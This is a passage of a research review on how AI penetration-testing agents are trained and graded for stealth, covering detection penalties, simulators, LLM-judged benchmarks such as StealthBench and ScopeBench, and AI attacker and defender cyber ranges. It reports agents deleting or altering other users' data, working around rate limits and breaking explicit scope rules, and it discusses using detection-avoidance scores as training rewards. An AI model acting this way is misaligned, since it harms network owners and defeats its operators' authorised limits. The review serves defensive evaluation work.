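A fixed penalty per action treats all actions as equally noisy, which can favor a short, noisy route over a longer, quieter one. For example, an agent might have two routes to a target. Route A takes four actions and has a 0.30 chance of detection, while route B takes ten actions and has a 0.05 chance. Success earns a reward of 100, each action subtracts 1, and detection doesn't end the run. If detection carries no penalty, A is worth 96 and B is worth 90, so the agent chooses A.

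Now let detection cost $L$ points. The expected values become

$$V_A = 100 - 4 - 0.30L, \qquad V_B = 100 - 10 - 0.05L$$

| Cost of detection, $L$ | Route A | Route B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 90 | A |
| 10 | 93 | 89.5 | A |
| 24 | 88.8 | 88.8 | Either |
| 100 | 66 | 85 | B |
| 1,800 | −444 | 0 | B or nothing |
| 2,500 | −654 | −35 | Nothing |

The agent switches to B at $L = 24$, where the six extra actions lose as many points as the 0.25 reduction in the chance of detection saves. Above $L = 1{,}800$, even B loses points on average, so the agent scores highest by doing nothing.

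A designer can set a hard limit instead, and train the agent to maximise its reward subject to

$$P(\text{detected}) \le 0.10$$

This rules out A and leaves B, whatever value of $L$ the designer might have chosen. In this example, any penalty between 24 and 1,800 has the same effect. The two approaches can give different results when the rewards change. If route A led to a target worth 200, the limit would still rule it out, but with a penalty the agent would keep choosing A until $L$ reached 424. With a penalty, anyone who raises the reward for success also raises the amount of noise the agent will accept, perhaps without meaning to.

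A limit on the chance of detection gives an agent no reason to stay well below it. If there were a third route with nine actions and a 0.10 chance of detection, an agent with a limit would choose it over B, doubling its chance of detection to save one action. Any detection penalty above 20 would prevent that. A limit can also be too strict. A limit of 0.04 would rule out every route.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each run or to the average over many runs. Constrained reinforcement learning commonly limits the average. An agent could meet an average of 0.10 by taking route A in a fifth of its runs and B in the rest, since 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. Without a separate penalty, this mixture earns 91.2 on average, more than the 90 from B alone, so training would favour it. A client who asked for a quiet test would then get a noisy one a fifth of the time. To prevent this,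 the designer has to apply the limit to the route chosen in each run.

Both methods also need a detector, or at least a believable model of one, to estimate the probability of detection. Even then, 100 test runs of route B would produce about five detections, give or take two, which is a rough basis for enforcing a limit.

### Charging the agent for risky places

The early attempts to go beyond a flat action cost used penalties rather than limits. They penalized the agent for going to certain places, whether or not anything there would have detected it.

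Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing*, borrowed the military idea of terrain and treated firewalls as obstacles. They turned a network of 122 hosts into an attack graph, a map of how an attacker can get from one position or weakness to the next. In one version, the agent lost 0.4 to 1.6 points at a firewall, depending on which protocol the firewall blocked. In another, the rewards stayed the same, but moves involving a firewall became at least 125 times less likely to succeed. The agent took 62 hops when the model did not account for firewalls, 91 with the penalty and 85 with the lower odds of success.

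A detour like this reduces exposure only if the firewalls it avoids carry a higher chance of detection than the extra hops do. If every hop carried a one in 500 chance of detection, the 29 extra hops would add up to about 5.6%. The experiment can't test this because it has no detector. The agent also had little reason to keep its detour short. It earned points for getting closer to the target and averaged about two points per hop even with the penalty, so the extra hops didn't lower its total score.

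*Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs* (Cody, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) looks at how an intruder gets stolen data out of a network. The researchers reasoned that an experienced attacker can guess at hidden defences from the services a machine runs, so they based the agent's penalties on those services. The agent lost 6 points for exploiting a machine that ran an authentication service, 4 for a data service and 2 for a security or common service. It lost one point less in each case for scanning, and if a machine ran several services, only the highest penalty applied. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3 to represent attackers who accept risk, are neutral about it or avoid it.

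The risk-avoiding agent's best route took five steps, compared with 11 for the neutral agent and 12 for the risk-accepting one. The risk-avoiding agent scored 68.3 despite facing the heaviest penalties. The same five steps would have drawn smaller penalties for the risk-accepting agent, but it scored only 57.8, so it missed a route that would have earned it a higher score. Luck or incomplete training, rather than caution, must therefore explain at least part of the gap between the two agents. Their second-best routes both took 19 steps.

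A honeypot is a decoy machine with no legitimate use, so any visit to it is suspicious. In *GAIL-PT*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) placed one in a simulated network of eight hosts, with a reward of −100 for the honeypot and +100 for each of two sensitive hosts. An agent that learned from scratch fell into the honeypot in every run at the start of training but later learned to avoid it. An agent that also learned from recorded examples of successful attacks avoided it from the start, apart from some lapses in the first few thousand runs. With the honeypot present, the agent without examples needed about 5,000 runs to find the best route, compared with 4,000 without it. But the honeypot never moved, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the agent knew its address. The agent therefore learned to avoid one known machine, which is much easier than recognising a decoy on an unfamiliar network.

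### Surveillance detection routes

In *Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain*, Huang, Cody and colleagues (2022) varied the agent's incentive to be cautious. A surveillance detection route is a path along which an attacker gathers information about a network while trying not to set off its defences. The agent earned 100 points for discovering every service on a chosen target and 1 point for each service it found elsewhere. The researchers multiplied the service penalties from the exfiltration study by 1, 3, 5 or 11, and also tested a multiplier of 15 for two of the three targets. The agent therefore lost 6 points for exploiting a machine with an authentication service at the lowest multiplier and 66 points at a multiplier of 11.

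Before training, the agent explored without learning in a warm-up phase. Whenever a scan earned more points than its penalty, the program marked that machine as a possible extra goal. It kept the best one in each part of the network, and these machines were then worth 100 points too. For example, if we ignore the rest of the reward, scanning a machine with three common services earns 3 points. The penalty is 1 point at scale 1, so the machine qualifies, but 3 points at scale 3, so it doesn't.

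The agent explored 207 services at scale 1 and 166 at scale 3. At scale 11, it explored 72 for one target and 104 for each of the other two. Huang and colleagues compare the lowest scale to hurried "smash and grab" operations and scale 11 to state-backed attackers, who have more time and more to lose.

The drop is large, but some of it comes from the warm-up phase. A higher penalty removes goals before training starts, so the cautious agent explores less partly because it has less to look for. This reasonably models a spy who ignores everything except one document, but it doesn't show that an agent learned to do the same job more quietly.

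The evidence on the riskiest machines is also unclear. The results table shows the agent controlling two of them at scale 1 and one at scale 3, while the discussion describes one at scale 1 and, for one target, two at scale 3. And because the simulation has no detector, it can show only that the agent leaves a smaller footprint, not that it is less likely to be detected.

Some designers penalize an agent's mistakes rather than the places it visits. *Pentest-R1* (2025) describes a language-model agent that earned 1 point for completing a task and lost 0.1 for each malformed or failed command, so ten failures would cancel a success. This penalty encourages the agent to avoid errors, but it doesn't apply to noisy actions that succeed, such as the two that raised alerts in the ten-step run on the finance server.

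### DYNAS: a defender that keeps count

With a fixed penalty per place, the tenth scan of a machine is penalized the same as the first. Real monitoring often adds up suspicious activity, as risk-based alerting does. *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a simulator based on NASimEmu. Each host has a detection level that accumulates and a multiplier for how closely the defender is monitoring it. When the level reaches a threshold, the defender isolates the host, patches it or monitors it more closely.

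Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scan adds 0.10 to a host's level, an attempted exploit adds 0.25, and the threshold is 0.70. One scan and two attempts bring the level to 0.60, and nothing happens. A third attempt takes it to 0.85 and triggers a response.

DYNAS also makes the network less predictable. At full difficulty, scans return wrong results between 1.5% and 7% of the time, depending on the type of scan. Actions have a 1.5% chance of timing out, and services have a 1% chance of temporarily disappearing. The defender's thresholds vary between 0.65 and 0.88. The agent earns points when it first gains full control of a sensitive host, and loses points for each action and when the defender responds.

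Hassan and colleagues compared four agents. Three, named GNN, Invariant and Attention after their network designs, choose a host and an action directly at each step. The fourth, Pen-DHRL, has two layers. A "manager" picks one of eight learned subgoals and usually keeps it for several steps, while a "worker" chooses actions to carry it out. The manager also receives the detection levels, thresholds and multipliers, averaged over all the hosts the agent can see.

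The agents were trained in one of three ways. Some faced all the defences from the start. Others trained in stages, with no defences for the first 30% of the time, mild ones for the next 30% and full ones for the rest. A third group trained without intrusion detection and faced it only in the final test. The table gives average results on one of the four test networks, which had about 83 hosts, 39 of them sensitive. Each run lasted at most 400 steps.

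| Agent | Full defences from the start | Staged training | No detection in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-DHRL | 29.6 hosts, 400 steps, score 217 | 30.4 hosts, 113 steps, score 249 | 27.8 hosts, 135 steps, score 200 |
| GNN | 1.0 hosts, 400 steps, score −30 | 28.5 hosts, 117 steps, score 254 | 30.6 hosts, 356 steps, score 91 |
| Invariant | 2.2 hosts, 397 steps, score −560 | 29.8 hosts, 139 steps, score 263 | 30.9 hosts, 348 steps, score 67 |
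| Attention | 1.1 hosts, 400 steps, score −523 | 27.4 hosts, 126 steps, score 253 | 26.9 hosts, 170 steps, score 205 |

Hassan and colleagues attribute the failures in the first column to the order in which rewards and penalties arrive. The agent is rewarded for a sensitive host only after discovering it, exploiting it and gaining higher permissions. An untrained agent acts at random and rarely completes all three steps, but it can trigger responses from the beginning. It therefore receives almost nothing but penalties, so stopping at once, for a score of about zero, looks better than continuing. Stopping is the right choice in the two-route example when $L$ is above 1,800, but in DYNAS it means giving up an attack that could have earned more than 200 points.

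The argument is sound, but the three simpler agents failed differently. Instead of quitting early, they ran for almost the full 400 steps, captured one or two hosts and kept losing points. Invariant finished at −560 and hadn't learned to quit, although stopping on its first move would have scored about zero. The clearest cases of early quitting came from Attention agents trained without detection. On the two hardest networks, they stopped after an average of 74 and 40 steps, having captured less than one host.

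Staged training helped every agent, and the simpler ones most. On the two hardest networks, the simpler agents captured no hosts when trained with full defences from the start, but captured between 9 and 18 after staged training. Staged training also removed most of Pen-DHRL's lead. Pen-DHRL still captured the most hosts, but all three simpler agents scored slightly higher in the table. So the order in which an agent encounters the defences may matter more than its architecture.

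The last two columns give the best indication of what practice against detection adds. GNN captured about 30 hosts either way, but with staged training it took a third as many steps and scored 254 instead of 91. The comparison assumes that the defences were equally strict in both tests. The improvement may not be stealth, because the study measured score, score per step, number of steps and hosts captured, but not how often the defender responded. An agent can raise its score by triggering fewer responses or by wasting fewer actions, and these results can't separate the two.

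The DYNAS agents can also read each host's detection level and threshold, so they know exactly how far they are from a response. No ordinary intruder would have this information. Hassan and colleagues justify the access by modelling an authorised test in which the client gives it to the testers, and they argue that without any visible sign of detection, stealth would be "unlearnable, not merely difficult". That goes too far, because an agent that sees only the penalties can still learn that some kinds of action tend to bring them on, and one with a memory can count its own actions against each host. It would manage its exposure less precisely, and researchers could measure the difference by hiding the levels and training the agents again. Until someone does this, the DYNAS results apply to a tester who can see the defender's console, and they probably overstate what an intruder without that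 view could achieve.

### From the simulator to a real network

Researchers use simulators because reinforcement learning needs far more practice than real machines can provide. Schwartz's simulator ran at least 17,000 actions a second on a laptop. Between two virtual machines, scanning a single port took a quarter of a second and an exploit took three to five seconds. The full training schedule in DYNAS involved about 20 million actions, which would take about two months at that speed even if every action were a single-port scan.

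Simulators are this fast because they omit details of real networks. A simulated scan is one action with a single penalty, however many requests a real scan would send. In NASimEmu, an exploit works whenever the matching service is running, although a real service may have a patch or an unusual configuration that blocks it. Agents in NASimEmu also can't steal and reuse passwords, which is one of the quietest ways to move through a network.

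Some evidence suggests that attack skills learned in simulation carry over to real software. Janisch and colleagues connected their simulator to a set of virtual machines with real operating systems and vulnerable services, and an agent trained only in simulation could attack them successfully. But nobody was defending those machines, because their framework, NASimEmu, models only the attacker. The test therefore shows that the agent's actions work on real software, but not how many alerts they would raise.

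Even moving agents between simulators is hard. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained agents in one simulator and ran them in another without retraining, using a translation layer to match up the states and actions. An agent that won 99.1% of its runs in its training simulator won 47.4% in a fairly similar one. With an added component that makes the two simulators' data look alike, it won 60.5% in the training simulator and 45.2% in the other, so the gap shrank mainly because the agent did worse in the training simulator. In a less similar simulator, the agent won all 20 runs with the added component and none without it.

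For virtual machines, Saika and colleagues report only how closely the translated agents' mix of action types matches that of an agent built for that environment. The match is close, but it doesn't show that the translated agents succeed as often, since agents can scan and exploit in the same proportions with different results. Saika and colleagues call direct use on such machines an open challenge, citing obstacles such as exploits that don't fit the installed version of a program, delayed or indirect evidence of whether an action worked, and services that behave inconsistently.

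Stealth probably transfers from simulators to real networks less well than attack skill does. Designers can check simulated exploits fairly directly, because an exploit either works on a real machine or it doesn't, but the penalties are mostly guesses. Cody and colleagues chose 6, 4 and 2 from expert judgement about which services organisations protect best, and note that different organisations may prefer a different scaling. In the two-route example, if route B is closely monitored on the real network, the true chance of detection there might be 0.40 instead of 0.05. An agent trained with $L = 100$ would still choose B, expecting 85 points, but would average 50, less than the 66 it would have averaged on the other route.

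For defenders, a rough penalty can still be useful. The expert who designed the network for Cody and colleagues deliberately included two configuration mistakes without telling most of the team. One placed a sensitive service that manages encryption keys among the ordinary business servers. The agents' best routes passed through that machine more often than any other, at more than one level of caution. A defender who sees this can move the service or monitor the machine more closely, then rerun the simulation to see how the routes change.

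## What do benchmarks that grade an agent's transcript show?

In a simulator, the designer sets a penalty for each kind of action before training begins. But a language-model agent can type almost any command, and nobody can list every noisy or careless thing it might do, so researchers have had other language models grade the transcript after a run. The most detailed test of this kind is StealthBench, which Dawson and Wood released in July 2026.

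### From eleven incidents to fourteen tasks

Dawson and Wood are security practitioners who had run autonomous agents against live targets. They started with 11 transcripts from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. A person had confirmed at least one OPSEC failure in each transcript. In one incident they describe, an agent found a working access key in a company's website code, then put it in a file it uploaded to the same company. The key ended up in the company's server logs and stopped working within hours.

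They sorted the failures into six kinds:

| Kind of failure | What it covers | Source transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Credential handling | Putting a discovered password or key where others can read it | 1 |
| Destructive operations | Deleting or altering the target's data or accounts | 2 |
| Detection cascade | Triggering defences with rapid or repetitive requests, or carrying on after a block | 1 |
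| Telemetry injection | Sending requests that identify the tool or its operator | 2 |
| Artefact contamination | Mixing working notes or internal reasoning into the report | 3 |
| Noise discipline | Taking actions that the objective doesn't need | 2 |

The benchmark's 14 tasks are based on these incidents. Each is a small web application with a deliberate vulnerability, and the agent has to recover a flag, a secret string that proves it succeeded. The agent can do this cleanly or recklessly. In one task, a user who should only be able to read projects can also create, change and delete them. The agent gets the flag whether it creates a throwaway project or overwrites an existing one.

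StealthBench prompts the agent to investigate the service, demonstrate any vulnerability and recover the flag. The prompt doesn't mention stealth or specify which accounts and data to leave alone. The benchmark therefore measures how agents behave by default, which may differ from how quietly they can behave when asked.

Dawson and Wood planned five runs of each task for eight models, or 560 in total. They repeated some batches because of provider errors and ended up with 771 usable runs. They excluded two other models because Claude Opus 5 refused the work every time and Gemini 3.5 Flash took no steps in 87% of its runs. The results therefore cover only models that attempted the tasks.

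### How the panel scores a run

GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 act as judges. Each judge reads the whole transcript along with a rubric describing what counts as a failure on that task, then returns a verdict of pass or fail and a score from 0 for a gross failure to 1 for perfect conduct. A run fails if at least two judges fail it, and the panel's score is the average of the three. An unreadable reply counts as a fail with a score of 0, which happened in 13 of 2,310 verdicts.

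Let $N$ be a model's number of valid runs, $N_{\text{clean}}$ the number it solved with a pass from the panel, $N_{\text{reckless}}$ the number it solved with a fail, and $s_i$ the panel's score for run $i$. The three measures are

$$\text{Safe success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{clean}}}{N}, \qquad \text{Reckless solve rate} = \frac{N_{\text{reckless}}}{N}$$

$$\text{Stealth@Solve} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{clean}}+N_{\text{reckless}}}\sum_{i\ \text{solved}} s_i$$

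For example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 95 of its 117 valid runs, 63 cleanly and 32 recklessly. Its safe success rate is therefore 53.8% (63/117), and its reckless solve rate is 27.4% (32/117). Its average panel score over the 95 solved runs was 0.656.

### What 771 runs showed

Across all models, agents succeeded in 68.4% of runs. They succeeded cleanly in 43.8% of runs and recklessly in 24.5%, so more than a third of the successes involved a failure of conduct. No model had a safe success rate above 54%.

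The table adds a column that gives every task the same weight, however often the model ran it.

| Model | Runs | Clean solves | Reckless solves | Safe success rate | With tasks weighted equally | Stealth@Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 63 | 32 | 53.8% | 45% | 0.656 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 52 | 39 | 52.5% | 44% | 0.578 |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 60 | 43 | 50.4% | 43% | 0.558 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 46 | 27 | 41.1% | 35% | 0.611 |
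| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 28 | 5 | 40.0% | 40% | 0.822 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 25 | 16 | 35.7% | 36% | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 24 | 20 | 34.8% | 34% | 0.540 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 40 | 7 | 34.8% | 30% | 0.843 |

The unequal numbers of runs bias the comparison, because Opus had ten runs on every task that it ever solved cleanly and between five and nine on each of the others. Dawson and Wood argue that using each model's own total prevents this bias, but it would do so only if the extra runs were spread evenly over the tasks. Weighting the tasks equally cuts Opus's lead over Nemotron from 14 percentage points to five. The top three models are too close to rank under either method.

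Results also varied widely by task, which an overall rate doesn't show. Opus was clean in 63 of 70 runs on seven tasks and in none of 47 runs on the other seven. On four tasks, no model produced a clean solve. In one of these, the target had to contact an outside address that the agent controlled. Agents solved this task in 70% of runs, but always with an address that was long-lasting or traceable to them. Dawson and Wood tested no human experts, so it is unclear whether a careful professional would have solved all four cleanly.

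At the other extreme, agents solved one task cleanly in all 64 runs. That task closely resembles the incident with the leaked access key, since the reckless route is to put a discovered key in an uploaded file. A controlled version of a real failure therefore doesn't necessarily reproduce it. The newer models may be more careful with keys, or the small test application may lack whatever led the original agent to act recklessly.

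Trinity has the highest Stealth@Solve and shares the lowest safe success rate. Dawson and Wood suggest that cautious models avoid reckless actions partly by avoiding difficult ones. The formulas would produce much the same pattern even without any caution. Suppose ten tasks have an obvious clean route and ten others have a tempting reckless one. A weak agent solves only the first ten, all cleanly. A strong agent also solves the first ten cleanly, but solves the other ten recklessly. Both have a safe success rate of 50%. But if clean solves score 1 and reckless ones 0, the weak agent's Stealth@Solve is 1.0 and the strong agent's is 0.5. The agents behaved identically on the tasks they both solved, but the weak agent scores higher because its failures drop out of the average.

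Something like this probably happened with Trinity, since 33 of its 40 clean solves came from the four tasks that agents overall most often solved cleanly. A model can therefore get a higher Stealth@Solve score because it can't solve the tasks on which others misbehave.

### How the reckless solves came about

To see what led to the reckless solves, Dawson and Wood examined eight transcripts that they chose for the agent's detailed written reasoning. Because of this selection, the sample can't show how common each pattern is. The written reasoning may also be incomplete, or may justify an action after the fact.

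One pattern was that the agent didn't stop once it had succeeded. On the project-management task, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the flaw and got the flag by the safer route of creating a throwaway project, then altered an existing project as well. In another run of the same task, it wrote that it should perhaps avoid destructive changes but still altered an existing project. It kept testing as though it had to cover every method.

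Another pattern was treating a defence as an obstacle to get around. When a target limits how many requests it accepts, a careful tester slows down or asks whether the objective needs more requests. In three transcripts, the agents instead looked for ways round the limit. On one of these tasks, Opus repeatedly reminded itself to be careful, but it meant using its remaining requests well while it tried more workarounds.

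Agents also lost track of who owned things. On a task about shared workspaces, Opus created disposable accounts and then used existing users' accounts as test inputs because their identifiers were convenient.

The test setup may have caused some of this behaviour. The software stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some rate limits required a wait of 60. Dawson and Wood reply that the clean solutions don't involve waiting, but they accept that the time limit makes it awkward for an agent on the wrong path to back off properly, and may push it towards workarounds. Running the rate-limit tasks again with a longer time limit would show how much this matters.

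The prompt was neutral, and an agent might leave existing accounts alone if told to. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with explicit rules. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent can reach the flag only by breaking a stated restriction, so it should stop without the flag. Clear instructions didn't reliably stop the agents. Eight models broke the restriction in 558 of 1,440 runs (39%), and Opus 4.8 did so in 30% of its runs. The rules did have some effect, since Opus recovered and submitted the flag in 81% of runs without restrictions and 9% with them. The agents were also under more pressure to break the rules than in most real work, because there was no permitted route to the flag.

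*Beyond Automation* (2026) found that models sometimes drifted outside the agreed targets even in penetration tests led by people. One model found another part of a network and began testing it, although the tester had authorised only two other parts.

### Harm, carelessness and visibility

No intrusion detector was running in any StealthBench task, so the scores don't measure the probability of detection, which a planner needs. *StealthCup* (2025), by contrast, used a contest in which attackers faced real intrusion detection systems.

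Several of the six categories don't concern visibility. Internal notes in a final report, for example, embarrass the tester in front of the client but produce no alert on the target's network. Credential handling, destructive operations and artefact contamination can be counted as mainly harm or carelessness, and they account for six of the 11 source transcripts. The boundary isn't sharp, because a deleted account often leads to a complaint and a leaked key can reveal the intruder.

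Good conduct can make an agent easier to detect. On a task about password resets, Opus registered its own test account and reset only that account's password, as an authorised tester should, and the panel gave it a perfect score. But a new account is a lasting trace that a defender can find, so an intruder who cared only about staying hidden would want to avoid creating one. A high StealthBench score is therefore better evidence that an agent is a considerate tester than that it is hard to detect.

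A small pilot study, Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, shows how a test can measure harm separately from noise. It ran four models against a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Automatic checks recorded whether the service kept working, how often the agent retrieved personal records and whether it put the plant into an unsafe state. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini did not interrupt the service but retrieved personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. On the plant, Claude Haiku found more of the known flaws than any other model, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks during that run. Each model ran only once per scenario, so the results don't support a ranking. StealthBench could use similar fixed checks to measure harm, leaving its judges to assess noise.

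Some of the carelessness isn't specific to hacking. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents for leaks of sensitive data on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and office work, with no attacker involved. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. An agent that mishandles a customer's data in an office task may well mishandle a key it discovers in a penetration test, for reasons unrelated to stealth.

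### How far to trust the judges

StealthBench's three judges were unanimous on 87.9% of the runs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.834. Both figures show that the judges were consistent with each other, but not that they were accurate, because there were no human experts' verdicts for comparison.

Models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. The number of independent judges that a panel of $k$ is worth is

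$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. For nine judges this gives about 2.2. If StealthBench's judges shared errors to the same degree, its panel of three would be worth about 1.7. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Model judgments that agree closely can also be accurate. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, nine model judgments had a kappa of 0.836, almost the same as StealthBench's. A typical judgment matched a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers matched each other (89.6%). Good and poor judges can therefore have the same kappa, and only a comparison with people can distinguish them.

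*ScopeBench* compares its judge with human experts. Five experts labelled 100 transcripts, and the judge flagged all 74 that a majority of them considered violations, along with nine of the 26 that the majority considered clean. In a second check, a single expert who hadn't seen the verdicts found violations in 36 of 50 transcripts the judge had flagged and in none of 50 it had cleared. If the same share of the StealthBench panel's reckless verdicts were false alarms (14 in 50), about 53 of its 189 reckless solves would have been clean, and the overall safe success rate would be about 51% instead of 44%. This estimate is rough, because whether an agent broke a stated rule is a narrower question than whether it was discreet. Even on the narrower question, the five experts were unanimous on only 68 of the 100 transcripts.

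Each of StealthBench's judges also graded runs by its own model. Dawson and Wood list this conflict as a limitation for two judges, but their results show it for all three. They point out that the judges aren't told which model produced a transcript, but that may not be enough. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the model's identity removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no such preference under blind judging when the material carried no trace of writing style. StealthBench transcripts contain both commands and the agent's written thoughts, so a judge could recognise its own style in some of them.

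The results show no obvious favouritism. The three models on the judging panel had the three highest reckless solve rates, at 39% for Kimi, 36% for GLM and 29% for Sol. These rates might have been even higher with outside judges. Because the individual verdicts are public, anyone can check whether each model judges its own transcripts more leniently than the other two judges do.

### PentestJudge: one requirement at a time

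*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) had already compared model judges with human experts on OPSEC itself. It breaks the question of whether an agent ran a good penetration test into a tree of requirements. A broad requirement, such as respecting the agreed scope, branches into narrower ones until each can be answered yes or no, for example whether the agent left a particular machine alone. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a branch has three requirements with weights 2, 1 and 1, and the agent meets only the first two, the branch scores 3/4.

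The requirements fall into three groups. Operational objectives cover what the agent achieved, such as gaining administrator rights. Operational security covers how discreetly it worked. Tradecraft covers persistence and thoroughness, such as trying several approaches before giving up.

The transcripts came from an agent running on GPT-4.1 that tried to take over part of a practice network of five Windows machines. It made an average of 138 tool calls per test. The judges could search the transcript and save notes, so they didn't have to read it all at once. Thirteen models judged three transcripts, five times each, and Caldwell and colleagues compared their answers with those of experienced penetration testers.

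The F1 score measured each judge's agreement with the expert. It combines how often the judge's positive answers are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect judge scores 1, and random answers scored 0.49. The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.83 and gave the same answer as the expert on 85% of requirements.

Operational security was the hardest group for nine of the 13 judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on objectives but only 0.50 on operational security, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.88. An objective usually leaves clear evidence in the transcript, because the agent either gained the access or didn't. Caldwell and colleagues explain that judging discretion requires knowing how security tools work and how they affect the target, which a transcript often doesn't show. This makes the lack of human validation in StealthBench more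 worrying, since a judge can be accurate overall but weak on the questions that matter for stealth. StealthBench's judges are newer models and may well be better at judging discretion, but their agreement with each other doesn't show that they are.

Caldwell and colleagues found grading errors that suggest some remedies. Several open models checked only a handful of tool calls, found no use of a forbidden account and reported that the agent had never touched it, although more than a hundred calls remained. A judge has to check every call to establish that the agent never used the account. Some judges confused guessing passwords against a live login with cracking a stolen, scrambled password. The difference matters to a defender because only guessing against a live login necessarily sends repeated login attempts to the target. Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent for scanning too little when the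 requirement was only to avoid repeating scans. More specific wording fixed the last two kinds of error.

PentestJudge's validation rests on three transcripts from one agent on one network, and the experts who graded them had also helped write the requirements. Graders of similar skill never disagreed on a transcript, unlike the five experts in *ScopeBench*. Narrow yes-or-no questions may partly explain the difference. A model's agreement with human graders also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's ratings of text summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with each of three experts, but at most 0.07 with any of five crowdworkers. PentestJudge was compared only with penetration testers, who might value restraint and thoroughness when grading stealth,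 while analysts who read alerts for a living might care more about what stands out in their logs.

### The dispute over publishing stealth tests

Dawson and Wood publicly released StealthBench's tasks, testing software, transcripts and verdicts. They argue that the benchmark is fundamentally defensive because each kind of failure gives defenders a chance to detect the agent, so a judge that can recognise a failure in a transcript could also monitor agents and flag a failure before it is complete. Red teams also benefit because they can test an agent before using it on a client's network and reject it if it deletes accounts. A quieter agent also gives the client's defenders more realistic practice. *StealthCup* is the clearest example of a defensive benefit, since the contest exposed blind spots in commercial and open-source detectors and produced data for testing later ones.

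The objection to these benchmarks is that an automatic grade can also serve as a training reward. Running and judging one StealthBench attempt costs about 45 US cents, cheap enough to repeat many times. Caldwell and colleagues propose using verdicts like PentestJudge's to train models to reach their objectives while meeting operational security requirements. *ScopeBench* suggests a similar use, to teach agents to stay within their authorised limits. A developer of attack tools could use the same method to reward an agent for being hard to notice. A monitor that stops an agent before a noisy action can also help attackers, because it makes the agent quieter no matter who is running it.

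The benefit and danger of StealthBench both seem fairly small. A monitor that reads transcripts helps only people who have them, such as a red team or a company that hosts the model. The victim of an intrusion sees only logs and alerts, and a criminal who runs an open model on private machines has no reason to share the transcript. The benchmark is also a poor training target for an intruder because it largely rewards restraint, such as leaving other people's accounts alone and stopping once the flaw is proven. An agent trained on it would learn what three language models rate as discreet, which may have little to do with what triggers a real detector. It might even learn to make its transcript look cleaner without changing its conduct, a possibility that Dawson and Wood list for future research.

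A test with a real detector would be more useful to defenders because it would show which attacks their software misses. The same information would give attackers a much better training signal. The case for open publication is therefore strongest for tests of harm and restraint. When a test shows which actions a working detector missed, its makers have good reason to give those results to the detector's developers first and to limit who can run the test thousands of times.

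## What happens when the network is monitored and defended?

A test with a defender on the network can show whether the defender notices the agent, which a transcript can't. Two related studies from 2026 put AI attackers and AI defenders in the same cyber ranges. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which built the agents, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two most realistic networks. Both companies therefore had a commercial interest in the results.

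### Guarding one machine or all of them

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes tests on two practice networks, one with six machines and one with 30. An attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour to collect flags from them. The researchers first left each network undefended, then added defenders, which were also language-model agents. They tried a defender on one machine in the attacker's likely path, a defender on every machine, and a central defender with administrator rights over the whole network.

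| Defenders | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, guarding a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One, in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine helped little, mostly because the attacker could go through a neighbouring machine with the same flaw. On the larger network, a central defender running on Opus worked as well as 30 separate defenders and cost $1.31 for the session, compared with $63 for the 30.

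The researchers summarise their results as a fall in attacker success to between 0 and 55%. That range excludes the single-machine placements, where the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags, and a run on a more realistic network, where the attacker took 11 of 13 machines.

The defenders that lost no flags succeeded by locking down the network, not by detecting anything. On the six-machine network, the central defender closed off every machine within three minutes. With no defender, the attacker had needed 29 minutes to get its first flag. A quieter attacker would have done no better, because the machines were already closed off. On the 30-machine network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable, which scored as a perfect defence but would be an outage for a business.

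### What early detection was worth

The researchers then moved to two more realistic networks. The enterprise network imitated a technology company with about 20 machines, of which the attacker discovered 13. The military exercise had about 15 machines, divided between a healthcare provider and a government agency. In both cases the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with administrator passwords and a full plan of the network. One version of the defender ran on Opus 4.6 and the other on alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers who can't send their data to an outside provider.

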